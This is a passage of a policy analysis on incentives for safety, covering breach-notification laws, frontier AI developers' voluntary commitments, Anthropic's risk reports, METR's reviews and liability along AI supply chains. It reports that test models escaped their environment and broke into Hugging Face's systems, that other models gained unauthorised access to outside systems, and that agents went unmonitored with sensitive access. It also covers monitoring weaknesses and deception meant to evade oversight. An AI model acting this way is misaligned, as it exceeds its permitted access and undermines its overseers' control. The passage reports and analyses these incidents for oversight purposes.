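Fourteen states began publishing lists of breaches during Vaaler and Greenwood's study, which made breaches in those states easier to find. To account for this, they repeated the analysis without breaches reported by state attorneys general, and again with only healthcare breaches, many of which firms report to the federal government. The results hardly changed. These checks deal with the published lists better than with the law's basic effect, which is to make firms that once kept quiet write to their customers, who may talk to the press.

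More complete reporting would lead Kim and colleagues to underestimate the fall in breaches. If firms disclose a larger share of their breaches and the recorded number still falls, the true number must have fallen even more, unless firms have stopped looking. They only have to disclose breaches they discover, which gives them the same weak incentive to monitor that Arlen and Kraakman found in strict corporate liability. But a firm that wanted to avoid discovering breaches would have little reason to appoint a technology executive and repair its controls.

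Identity theft is a useful alternative measure, because victims report it themselves. Murciano-Goroff cites research by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), who found that disclosure laws reduced it by an average of 6.1%. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a fall between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change over the full 15 years. Even a lasting fall would not prove that firms had become more careful, because customers who receive a notice can prevent some of the harm themselves by watching for suspicious charges.

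The details of the law also seem to matter. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, basic disclosure requirements and rights to sue had small effects, but laws that also made firms notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches increased these reports by 4%. This may be because people who receive many letters about trivial breaches stop reading them, although the figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

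### Security staff and publicists

Notification laws let researchers study what firms do once customers and journalists know about a failure. Bana and colleagues matched breach records to about 200 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. The 2022 version of their paper compares more than 1,400 breached firms with tens of thousands that had no recorded breach, over the six months before and after each breached firm's first breach.

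After a breach, firms became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month, and also 2.1 points more likely to advertise a job in law or public relations. Both increases were largest three to six months after the announcement. Advertising for unrelated jobs did not rise, which makes it less likely that the breached firms were simply growing.

The type of breach mattered too. After hacking or card fraud, the increase for security jobs was 3.6 points. Firms that had lost paper files or portable devices advertised no more security jobs than before, presumably because network security specialists can do little to prevent such losses.

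The final version, published in MIS Quarterly in 2025, also puts the rise for cybersecurity jobs at about two percentage points. It reports that firms often recruited public relations staff before security staff. On average, a breached firm was willing to spend an extra $61,961 a year on wages for security, public relations and legal workers combined, which is too little to hire one experienced American security specialist. The 2022 version cites an estimate of $8.64 million for the average cost of a breach in the United States, about 140 times the extra spending on wages.

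These figures don't cover a firm's whole response, because during a breach it will often hire outside investigators and may retrain its own staff, neither of which requires a job advertisement. But the small increase in job advertisements fits the evidence that customers and investors soon lose interest in a breach.

Hiring security staff is mostly substantive investment in the terms used here, while hiring lawyers and publicists is mostly symbolic. The division is rough, since a privacy lawyer may persuade a firm to stop collecting data it doesn't need, and a security analyst may write reports that nobody reads. Bana and colleagues found increased demand for security analysts and database administrators but not for network architects. They take this as a sign that firms were trying more to detect attacks than to prevent them.

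#### Public attention and hiring

When attention to a breach rose sharply, firms shifted their hiring towards security and away from law and public relations. Bana and colleagues, who measured attention through online news coverage and Google searches, conclude that public scrutiny gives firms a reason to address the cause of a breach as well as its aftermath.

The size of the breach does not fully explain this. Among breaches of a million records or fewer, the number of exposed records correlated only weakly with the number of news articles. But journalists may write more about firms that were obviously careless, and those firms also have more to fix. Some of the repairs attributed to press attention may therefore be ones the firms would have made anyway.

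Investor pressure did not have the same effect. Listed firms increased their legal and public relations hiring more than private firms did, while the increase in security hiring was clear only among private firms. When a share price recovers within days, managers have a reason to calm investors quickly, but a new security team takes much longer to show results.

### Incident reports from AI developers

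California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. Like data breaches, these incidents can be hard for victims to trace, and the best evidence is usually in the firm's own logs. As with breaches, requiring firms to report only the incidents they know about discourages them from looking for others.

Breach notices differ from developers' reports under SB 53 most in who receives them. A breach notice goes to the people affected and often reaches the press, while an SB 53 report goes to a state office, which keeps it confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. Customers can't punish a company they can't identify, so the reports themselves should cause little reputational loss.

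Confidential reporting may still be useful. Identity theft fell where firms had to notify regulators, which suggests that officials can act on information that customers ignore. State attorneys general could recognise a stolen list of social security numbers without much technical help, but an official who receives a report about an agent that evaded its controls needs to understand the system well enough to ask for the right changes.

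Breach laws also define the event more clearly. California's original law, for example, covered a person's name together with information such as a social security number or a password. SB 53's requirement of death or injury excluded the intrusion at Hugging Face. A broader definition would cover such cases, but if every bypassed paywall required a report, officials might overlook the serious incidents, much as customers may ignore breach notices when they receive too many.

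When an AI incident does become public, it often attracts far more attention than an ordinary data breach. Bana and colleagues found that attention increases hiring at breached firms and shifts it towards people who can fix the problem. The increase in hiring is more likely to apply to AI developers than the shift towards real repairs. A breached firm can recruit from an established profession and install patches that other firms have already tested. A developer whose agents escaped from a test environment can easily hire a publicist, but may not know which specialists could prevent another escape.

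AI reporting laws will also be harder to evaluate than breach laws because there are so few frontier developers to compare. Officials could make this easier by asking each developer what share of its agents' activity it monitors. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in one year and 60 in the next. If it monitored 10% of its agents' activity in the first year and 30% in the second, and total activity stayed the same, the true number of incidents probably fell by half.

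## Frontier developers' safety commitments

Frontier developers have promised much more about safety than any law required. A company that breaks one of these voluntary promises usually faces no fine and keeps its permission to operate. Any penalty depends on customers, investors, staff or officials noticing the breach and deciding to act on it.

Suppose a developer has promised a testing programme that costs $50 million a year. If outsiders found out that it had broken the promise, it would lose $200 million in goodwill, but the chance of that is only 20%. The expected loss is $40 million, so the developer saves money by dropping the programme. If the promise were easy to check and the chance were 80%, the expected loss would be $160 million and the developer would keep testing. A developer that works this out in advance will prefer to make a vague promise, because outsiders would find it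 harder to check.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", but the text did not specify how large those teams should be or what they should be able to stop.

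Sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with limits on severe risks and to devote "sufficient resources" to following it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

Many of today's safety frameworks grew out of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, before those commitments, in September 2023.

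| Promise | Staff | Computing power | Internal controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "Empowering" trust and safety teams | None | Testing, insider-threat detection, limits on access to model weights |
| Seoul, 2024 | "Sufficient resources", with no amount | Covered only by the same phrase | Risk limits, and no development or release above them |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | A new team to work on controlling future systems | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by then | None |
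| Anthropic, September 2023 to February 2026 | An officer responsible for the policy | None | Regular tests, and a pause if safeguards fell behind |

OpenAI's promise is the only one in the table that puts a number on resources.

### How well they kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

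The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The weakest category was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%. The next weakest category was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

Only Google and the startup Inflection met the criterion for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Both had made their teams' assessments part of their pre-launch checks. Anthropic was the only company to show that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

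A company that scored zero may still have acted, since companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret and had not promised to publish most of this information. A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published descriptions of what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Two months can hardly explain such a gap, so the first group was probably already doing more before signing.

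The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues published their scores two years after the first companies signed. For most of those two years, a company that neglected a promise ran little risk of anyone documenting it.

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul also scored poorly. In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a defined capability level at which the company would pause development. The scores are not comparable with those from the White House study, which looked for evidence of what companies had done, because SaferAI assessed what they had written.

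The Future of Life Institute's index covers both. In December 2025 no company got an overall grade above C+, and the 2026 edition still found basic controls missing. At xAI, for example, test results were not linked to release decisions. METR instead looked inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Such assessments can catch weaknesses that a company would not publish, but only at companies that agree to take part.

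### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

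OpenAI said that spreading the team's members across its other research groups would help it achieve its safety goals. It later told US senators that the 20% was always meant for safety work throughout the company. This interpretation makes the promise very hard to check, because much of the computing that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, could count as safety work or as product development.

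The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured as of 2023 and none of what it would buy later. OpenAI has put its capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 figure is about 2% of the 2025 one. The real share could have been higher if the "secured" computing included capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

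OpenAI lost staff over the broken promise but did not obviously lose business. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started a rival company that raised $1 billion within months. The former researcher cited earlier estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. That month the company said 200 million people used ChatGPT each week, twice as many as in the previous November. In October investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion.

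The employees who care most about a safety promise are often the ones who do the safety work. When they resign in protest, they punish the company for breaking its word, but they also further reduce its safety capacity. Some of them join competitors, so the industry loses less safety capacity than the company does.

A legal penalty may still follow, because the pledge is part of the state attorneys general's case against OpenAI.

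### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This conditional promise seems to have produced some controls. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so under its policy it released the model with tighter security and with classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous exchanges.

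One of those controls had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the classifiers did not run on the platforms where people outside the company gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. A company can build a safeguard because it promised to and still not check that it works everywhere.

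In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In an October exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

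The promise had also become far more expensive to keep. Anthropic had little revenue in 2023. At its recent rate of revenue, a pause that reduced sales by 10% for three months would cost it about $1.7 billion. A fear of bad publicity that was enough to make Anthropic keep the promise in 2023 may have been much too weak by 2026.

Kaplan's argument is partly reasonable, since a pause by one developer might only give the lead to a less careful one. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and the value of a unilateral promise was that it did not depend on them. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model above the risk limits, with no exception for a company whose rivals continue.

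#### Reports in place of a pause

Anthropic now relies more on publishing regular reports about its risks. In a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) assessed the danger from unintended behaviour by the company's models and published reviews by colleagues and by METR. The August 2026 *Risk Report* devotes more than 60 pages to this danger and describes in detail how Anthropic monitors AI agents inside the company.

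A duty to report supports some lasting capacity, because people have to run the monitoring, test whether it works and write up the results. But a bad result no longer commits Anthropic to stop, so the people who write the report can find a serious problem and have no power to delay a model.

#### The critics' case

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) explains the center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

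The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. This mix makes the group harder to dismiss than a single campaign, but its members have different complaints. Some work for companies that compete with Anthropic or favour open models, so they have a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation.

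Amodei replied to similar criticism in October with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had little choice. These examples show that the company sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier, as the old promise might have required.

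#### What the change cost Anthropic

The policy change did not visibly hurt Anthropic's funding. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in a funding round in February 2026, shortly before the change. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share offering in November raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and then fell closer to $1 trillion. The policy change is unlikely to have caused the fall, because it was nine months old and the critics' statement was already public when trading began. AI shares had also been falling generally.

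The effect on staffing is harder to measure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over the risk of human extinction, and *AISN #81* describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon was one of more than 5,000 employees and left seven months after the policy change, so the resignation is weak evidence of that decision's effect. Still, Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from the AI safety community, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers now consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. If this view spreads, Anthropic would find safety researchers the hardest recruits to replace.

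### What METR learned about Anthropic

METR has read private versions of several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, METR found that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it (METR, 2026).

The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means that AI systems act on aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the "low" rating was probably correct. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

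They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

A low risk rating is poor evidence of a large safety capacity, because a model with limited capabilities can be fairly safe even if its developer's safeguards are weak. The developer would need better safeguards before making the model more capable.

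For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues examined only Anthropic's internal report, not the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The company also deserves some credit for what it published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights problems including an instance in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

#### A team inside the company

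In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR published its first findings from wider access in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

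Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The concern is sensible, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

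In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks that trust in METR as a check is misplaced. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR's published criticism shows that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would keep giving METR access after a finding that threatened a major release.

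### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a useful test of what publicity can achieve. OpenAI announced that two models it was testing internally had left their test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, but it may have expected the news to come out anyway, since Hugging Face had no reason to keep it secret.

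The intrusion did not meet SB 53's criterion of death or injury. The law can also apply when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the intrusion did not meet the threshold.

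State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. That bill would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified, although OpenAI could have argued that data theft was much less serious than the mass casualties and very costly damage the bill was meant to address.

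#### Other developers searched their records

Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company found in August while collecting records to share with METR. The incident had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

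This resembles the effect of press releases about workplace safety, which improved compliance at firms they did not mention. Anthropic may have started its search before OpenAI's announcement, but the timing suggests that the publicity at least hurried it. The search also produced tools that will have lasting value if Anthropic keeps them and runs them again.

The fourth incident shows the limits of publicity. Customers and journalists could not have reacted to it in January because Anthropic did not know about it. It was discovered only because an outside reviewer asked for records, which suggests that a firm's obligation to share its logs can matter as much as its obligation to announce what it finds.

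#### What OpenAI changed

Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework because of the intrusion. OpenAI also became the first major developer to seek changes to SB 53, which it had once opposed, when it asked for the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation. It has a commercial reason to support such a rule, since it has already faced the embarrassment of disclosure and would benefit if competitors had to pay for the same monitoring.

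There is much less evidence of new safety capacity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, but it has not published how many people it added or how much more it spends on watching models during tests. The dismissals described earlier also removed two people who had worked on the investigation. California's attorney general began investigating the company in August, so even a large rise in spending since then could not be attributed to publicity alone.

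### Safety statements to investors

A public share offering adds a legal penalty to safety promises that previously depended on goodwill. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement a company files to sell shares contains a false statement about something important or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

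The damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price, and the company can avoid paying for any part of the fall that had another cause. Suppose Anthropic's filing had contained a false claim about its safeguards, and the discovery that it was false pushed the shares 10% below the offering price. Investors who had bought the $81 billion of shares in the offering could claim about $8.1 billion, which is 8,100 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

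The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 also covers public statements outside the filing, such as blog posts and safety frameworks. Investors who sue under it must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

Investors have already used these laws against companies with poor safety records. In 2010 an explosion at a mine owned by Massey Energy, an American coal company, killed 29 people. Investors claimed that Massey had misled them about its safety, and the case settled for $265 million. Unlike investors in AI developers, investors in mining companies can compare a company's statements with official inspections and injury rates. Reviews like METR's could begin to provide a similar check on AI developers.

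The difference between what a developer publishes and what it knows will be especially important in such suits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the August risk report. The public version stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two, while the private version said a larger speed-up was plausible. The public statement may have been a fair summary of an uncertain estimate, but a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly ask about it.

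On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on the models it expected to build rather than on current ones. Given the timing, Anthropic may have wanted its filing to be consistent with METR's assessment, though it may have already planned the change.

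Investor suits also encourage careful wording. Courts usually treat a phrase like "safety-first culture" as too vague to be false, whereas a claim that a particular filter runs on all traffic is easy to test. Warning investors about risks also gives companies some protection. Nolan notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred.

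To avoid a false filing, the people who write it need to know about incidents across the company, which gives the company good reason to keep reliable logs and report serious incidents to senior managers. The Securities Act of 1933 gives little reason to stay ignorant, because the company is liable for a false filing whether or not it knew the truth. Rule 10b-5 discourages ignorance less, because it is harder to prove that a company lied about a problem it never looked for.

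Neither law makes a developer pay for the harm itself. If an AI agent damages a stranger's business and the developer's share price does not move, investors have no loss to claim. When investors do recover money, it goes to them rather than to the victim. Claims over a registration statement expire after three years at most. After that, investors rely mainly on Rule 10b-5, under which a company's ignorance can help its defense.

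## Firms that use AI: sanctions passed along the supply chain

If a court orders a bank to compensate people it wrongly refused loans because of a model it bought, the bank can train its loan officers and review more refusals, but it usually can't retrain the model. The developer could, but the order doesn't require the developer to do anything.

The bank's loss can still reach the developer. The bank may insist on a lower price, offer to pay more for a safer model, or switch to another supplier. Its contract may also include an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover certain losses. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over material its AI software had generated. An indemnity moves the cost of the harms it covers to the developer, which can change the product.

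Other contract terms keep the cost with the deployer. Suppose the bank pays $200,000 a year for the model, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the bank has to pay $5 million in damages, it can recover at most 4% of that. Threatening to leave may not help either, because losing one customer has little effect on a large developer.

Sometimes the deployer doesn't know which supplier to blame. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a résumé-reading program that may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with another company's ranking program. Employers often get only a summary of how such tools work, and vendors see little of how their tools perform at each employer.

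### One developer and many customers

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how much of the pressure to invest in safety reaches a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Each customer's profit is its sales minus its production costs, the cost of AI accidents, the developer's fee and its own safety spending. The developer's profit is the fees it collects minus the cost of running the model and its own safety spending. Accidents cost the developer nothing directly, but it invests in safety because customers will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents.

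The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each customer over the fee. Each customer then decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally how much to produce.

Tsoy measures safety work by the number of training examples a firm collects. Each customer collects

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where n is the developer's number of examples. The exponent ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the customer's particular use. The total that the customer wants its system to have, counted in examples of its own, is k_m:

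k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the accident cost that more training can reduce, β is how quickly training reduces it, A is how strongly the customer's profit depends on its costs, and λ is what the customer pays for each example.

Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5, so the value of the developer's examples to each customer is the square root of their number. There are 100 customers, and each example costs $1, whether the developer or a customer collects it.

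| Developer's examples | Their worth to each customer | Each customer adds | Safety of each product | Total cost to all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 | About $8,100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | About $7,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | About $10,000 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 | About $14,400 |

Customers add examples only until the total reaches 100, because beyond that another example costs them more than it saves. When the developer does more, customers therefore do less, and safety stays at 100 until the developer passes 10,000 examples. After that, customers have nothing left to cut, so the total rises.

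These firms can reach 100 at the lowest cost if the developer collects 2,500 examples. With a flat subscription fee and half of the bargaining power, the developer receives only half of what its work saves the customers, so it collects only 625. The customers would gain by paying jointly for the rest, but each bargains separately.

In this example the developer's underinvestment wastes money but makes no product less safe, because customers add the missing safety themselves. Underinvestment reduces safety when customers have stopped adding their own and depend entirely on the developer. The developer invests even less if it charges by the amount of text the model processes. Such a charge raises the cost of everything the customer sells, so the customer loses more than a dollar for each dollar the developer gains.

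Competition between customers has the opposite effect. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take business from its rivals, so it has a reason to invest more than would be best for the industry's combined profit.

#### Fines, audits and subsidies

A fine for accidents raises b, the avoidable cost of accidents. If β is 1, a fine that raises b by 44% raises the safety of each product from 100 to 120. A subsidy for customers' safety work also raises the total, by lowering λ.

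Requirements on the developer may not make products safer, because customers can respond by doing less safety work themselves. If an audit forced the developer in this scenario to go from 625 examples to 2,500, each customer would cut its own work from 75 examples to 50. The industry would save money, but no product would become safer. To improve safety, the audit would have to require more than 10,000 examples. A subsidy for the developer also fails to improve safety as long as customers are still adding their own examples. A minimum standard for the finished product avoids this problem if it is set above 100. But a very strict audit or product standard could lead customers to give up AI or the developer to leave the market.

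Making the developer pay part of its customers' existing liability changes only the fees it charges them. If the developer expects to pay $4 million of a customer's accident costs, it charges that customer $4 million more, and both do as much safety work as before. Adding a new liability to the existing one can increase safety if training prevents most of the accidents the new liability covers. If training can't prevent them, the extra cost mainly makes AI less profitable, and firms invest less.

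Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly and that customers know how much safety work the developer has done before they agree on a fee. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, such as a chatbot's wrong advice about cancelling a booking. It therefore applies much better to a travel agency's chatbot than to the escape of OpenAI's agents.

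### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a firm that adapts the developer's system for a particular use. In this setting, if a regulator sets a low safety standard for the adapting firm alone, the product can end up less safe than with no standard.

In the paper's simplest example, safety is a score, the product's revenue rises with it, and each firm's cost grows with the square of what it adds. Without regulation, the score reaches 0.5. If the firms split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. If the regulator then requires the adapting firm to reach 0.49, the developer can stop all its safety work, because it knows the adapting firm will have to meet the requirement alone to stay in business. The score falls only to 0.49, but the adapting firm's profit drops from about 0.19 to almost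 nothing.

Lowering the standard to 0.4 does more damage, since the developer still does nothing and the score falls to 0.4. Below 0.375 the standard has no effect, because the developer would lose more in revenue by doing nothing than it would save on safety.

Standards for both firms can solve the problem. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the adapting firm has to bring the product to 1, the score doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm already wanted the other to do more but had no way to enforce a promise to do so.

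Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining is probably important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on their shares of the revenue before the developer does its work, so a developer that leaves everything to its customer keeps the same share. In Tsoy's model, they agree on the fee afterwards, and a customer left with more work pays less. If this explains the difference, weak rules for deployers are most likely to backfire where long contracts fix the price in advance.

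### Making the user liable for following AI advice

Customers often can't tell how accurate an AI system is. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) study this problem in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In their model, a professional such as an engineer or a doctor asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something risky. The system sometimes relies on false information, in which case its answer is no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay to check the answer, but checking doesn't catch every error.

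In one of the paper's numerical examples, going ahead is worth 4 to the professional but has a 30% chance of doing harm of 20 to other people, which would also cost the professional 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of unreliable answers.

If the professional is liable for the harm, the professional's decision depends on how often the system has reliable information. If it has it less than about 14% of the time, the professional doesn't go ahead. Between 14% and 89%, the professional checks any answer that favours going ahead, and above 89% follows it without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the professional never checks, because the possible damage to reputation is too small to justify checking.

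But making the professional liable gives the developer no reason to make the system more accurate. Customers can't see the improvement, so they won't pay extra for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the harm. Making the developer liable does lead it to invest. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that it can be better to make the user liable while AI systems still need checking, but that the developer should be liable once the systems are accurate enough to follow unchecked.

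One possible compromise is to hold users liable unless they check the AI's answer, and the developer liable if they do. This encourages checking and still gives the developer a reason to invest in safety where users check. But some users would check only to escape liability, and a court would need proof of the check and sometimes of what the user found. Law firms and hospitals could keep such records fairly easily, but an office worker who asks a chatbot a quick question probably wouldn't keep any.

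If customers could see how accurate each system was, the problem would largely disappear. They would pay more for accuracy, and making the user liable would give both sides the right incentives. This is consistent with Tsoy's result that it hardly matters who pays for accidents, because Tsoy assumes customers can see the developer's work. When they can't, it matters a great deal who pays. An indemnity can help in that case too, because a developer that has promised to pay for certain errors has a reason to prevent them even if nobody can observe its work.

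### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to make AI tools for hiring and promotion easier to judge from outside. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for these decisions must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools. The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but the law does not require the tool to pass.

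An employer that breaks the law can owe $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. For that study, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Outsiders can't check this, so the study calls the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

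Employers also have a good reason not to publish a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination suit that might cost far more than the fine. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected members of each group, or gave them high scores, at more than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. American regulators use 0.8 as a rough threshold when testing for discrimination. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

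The risk of a fine was low. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department waited for complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. It found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set.

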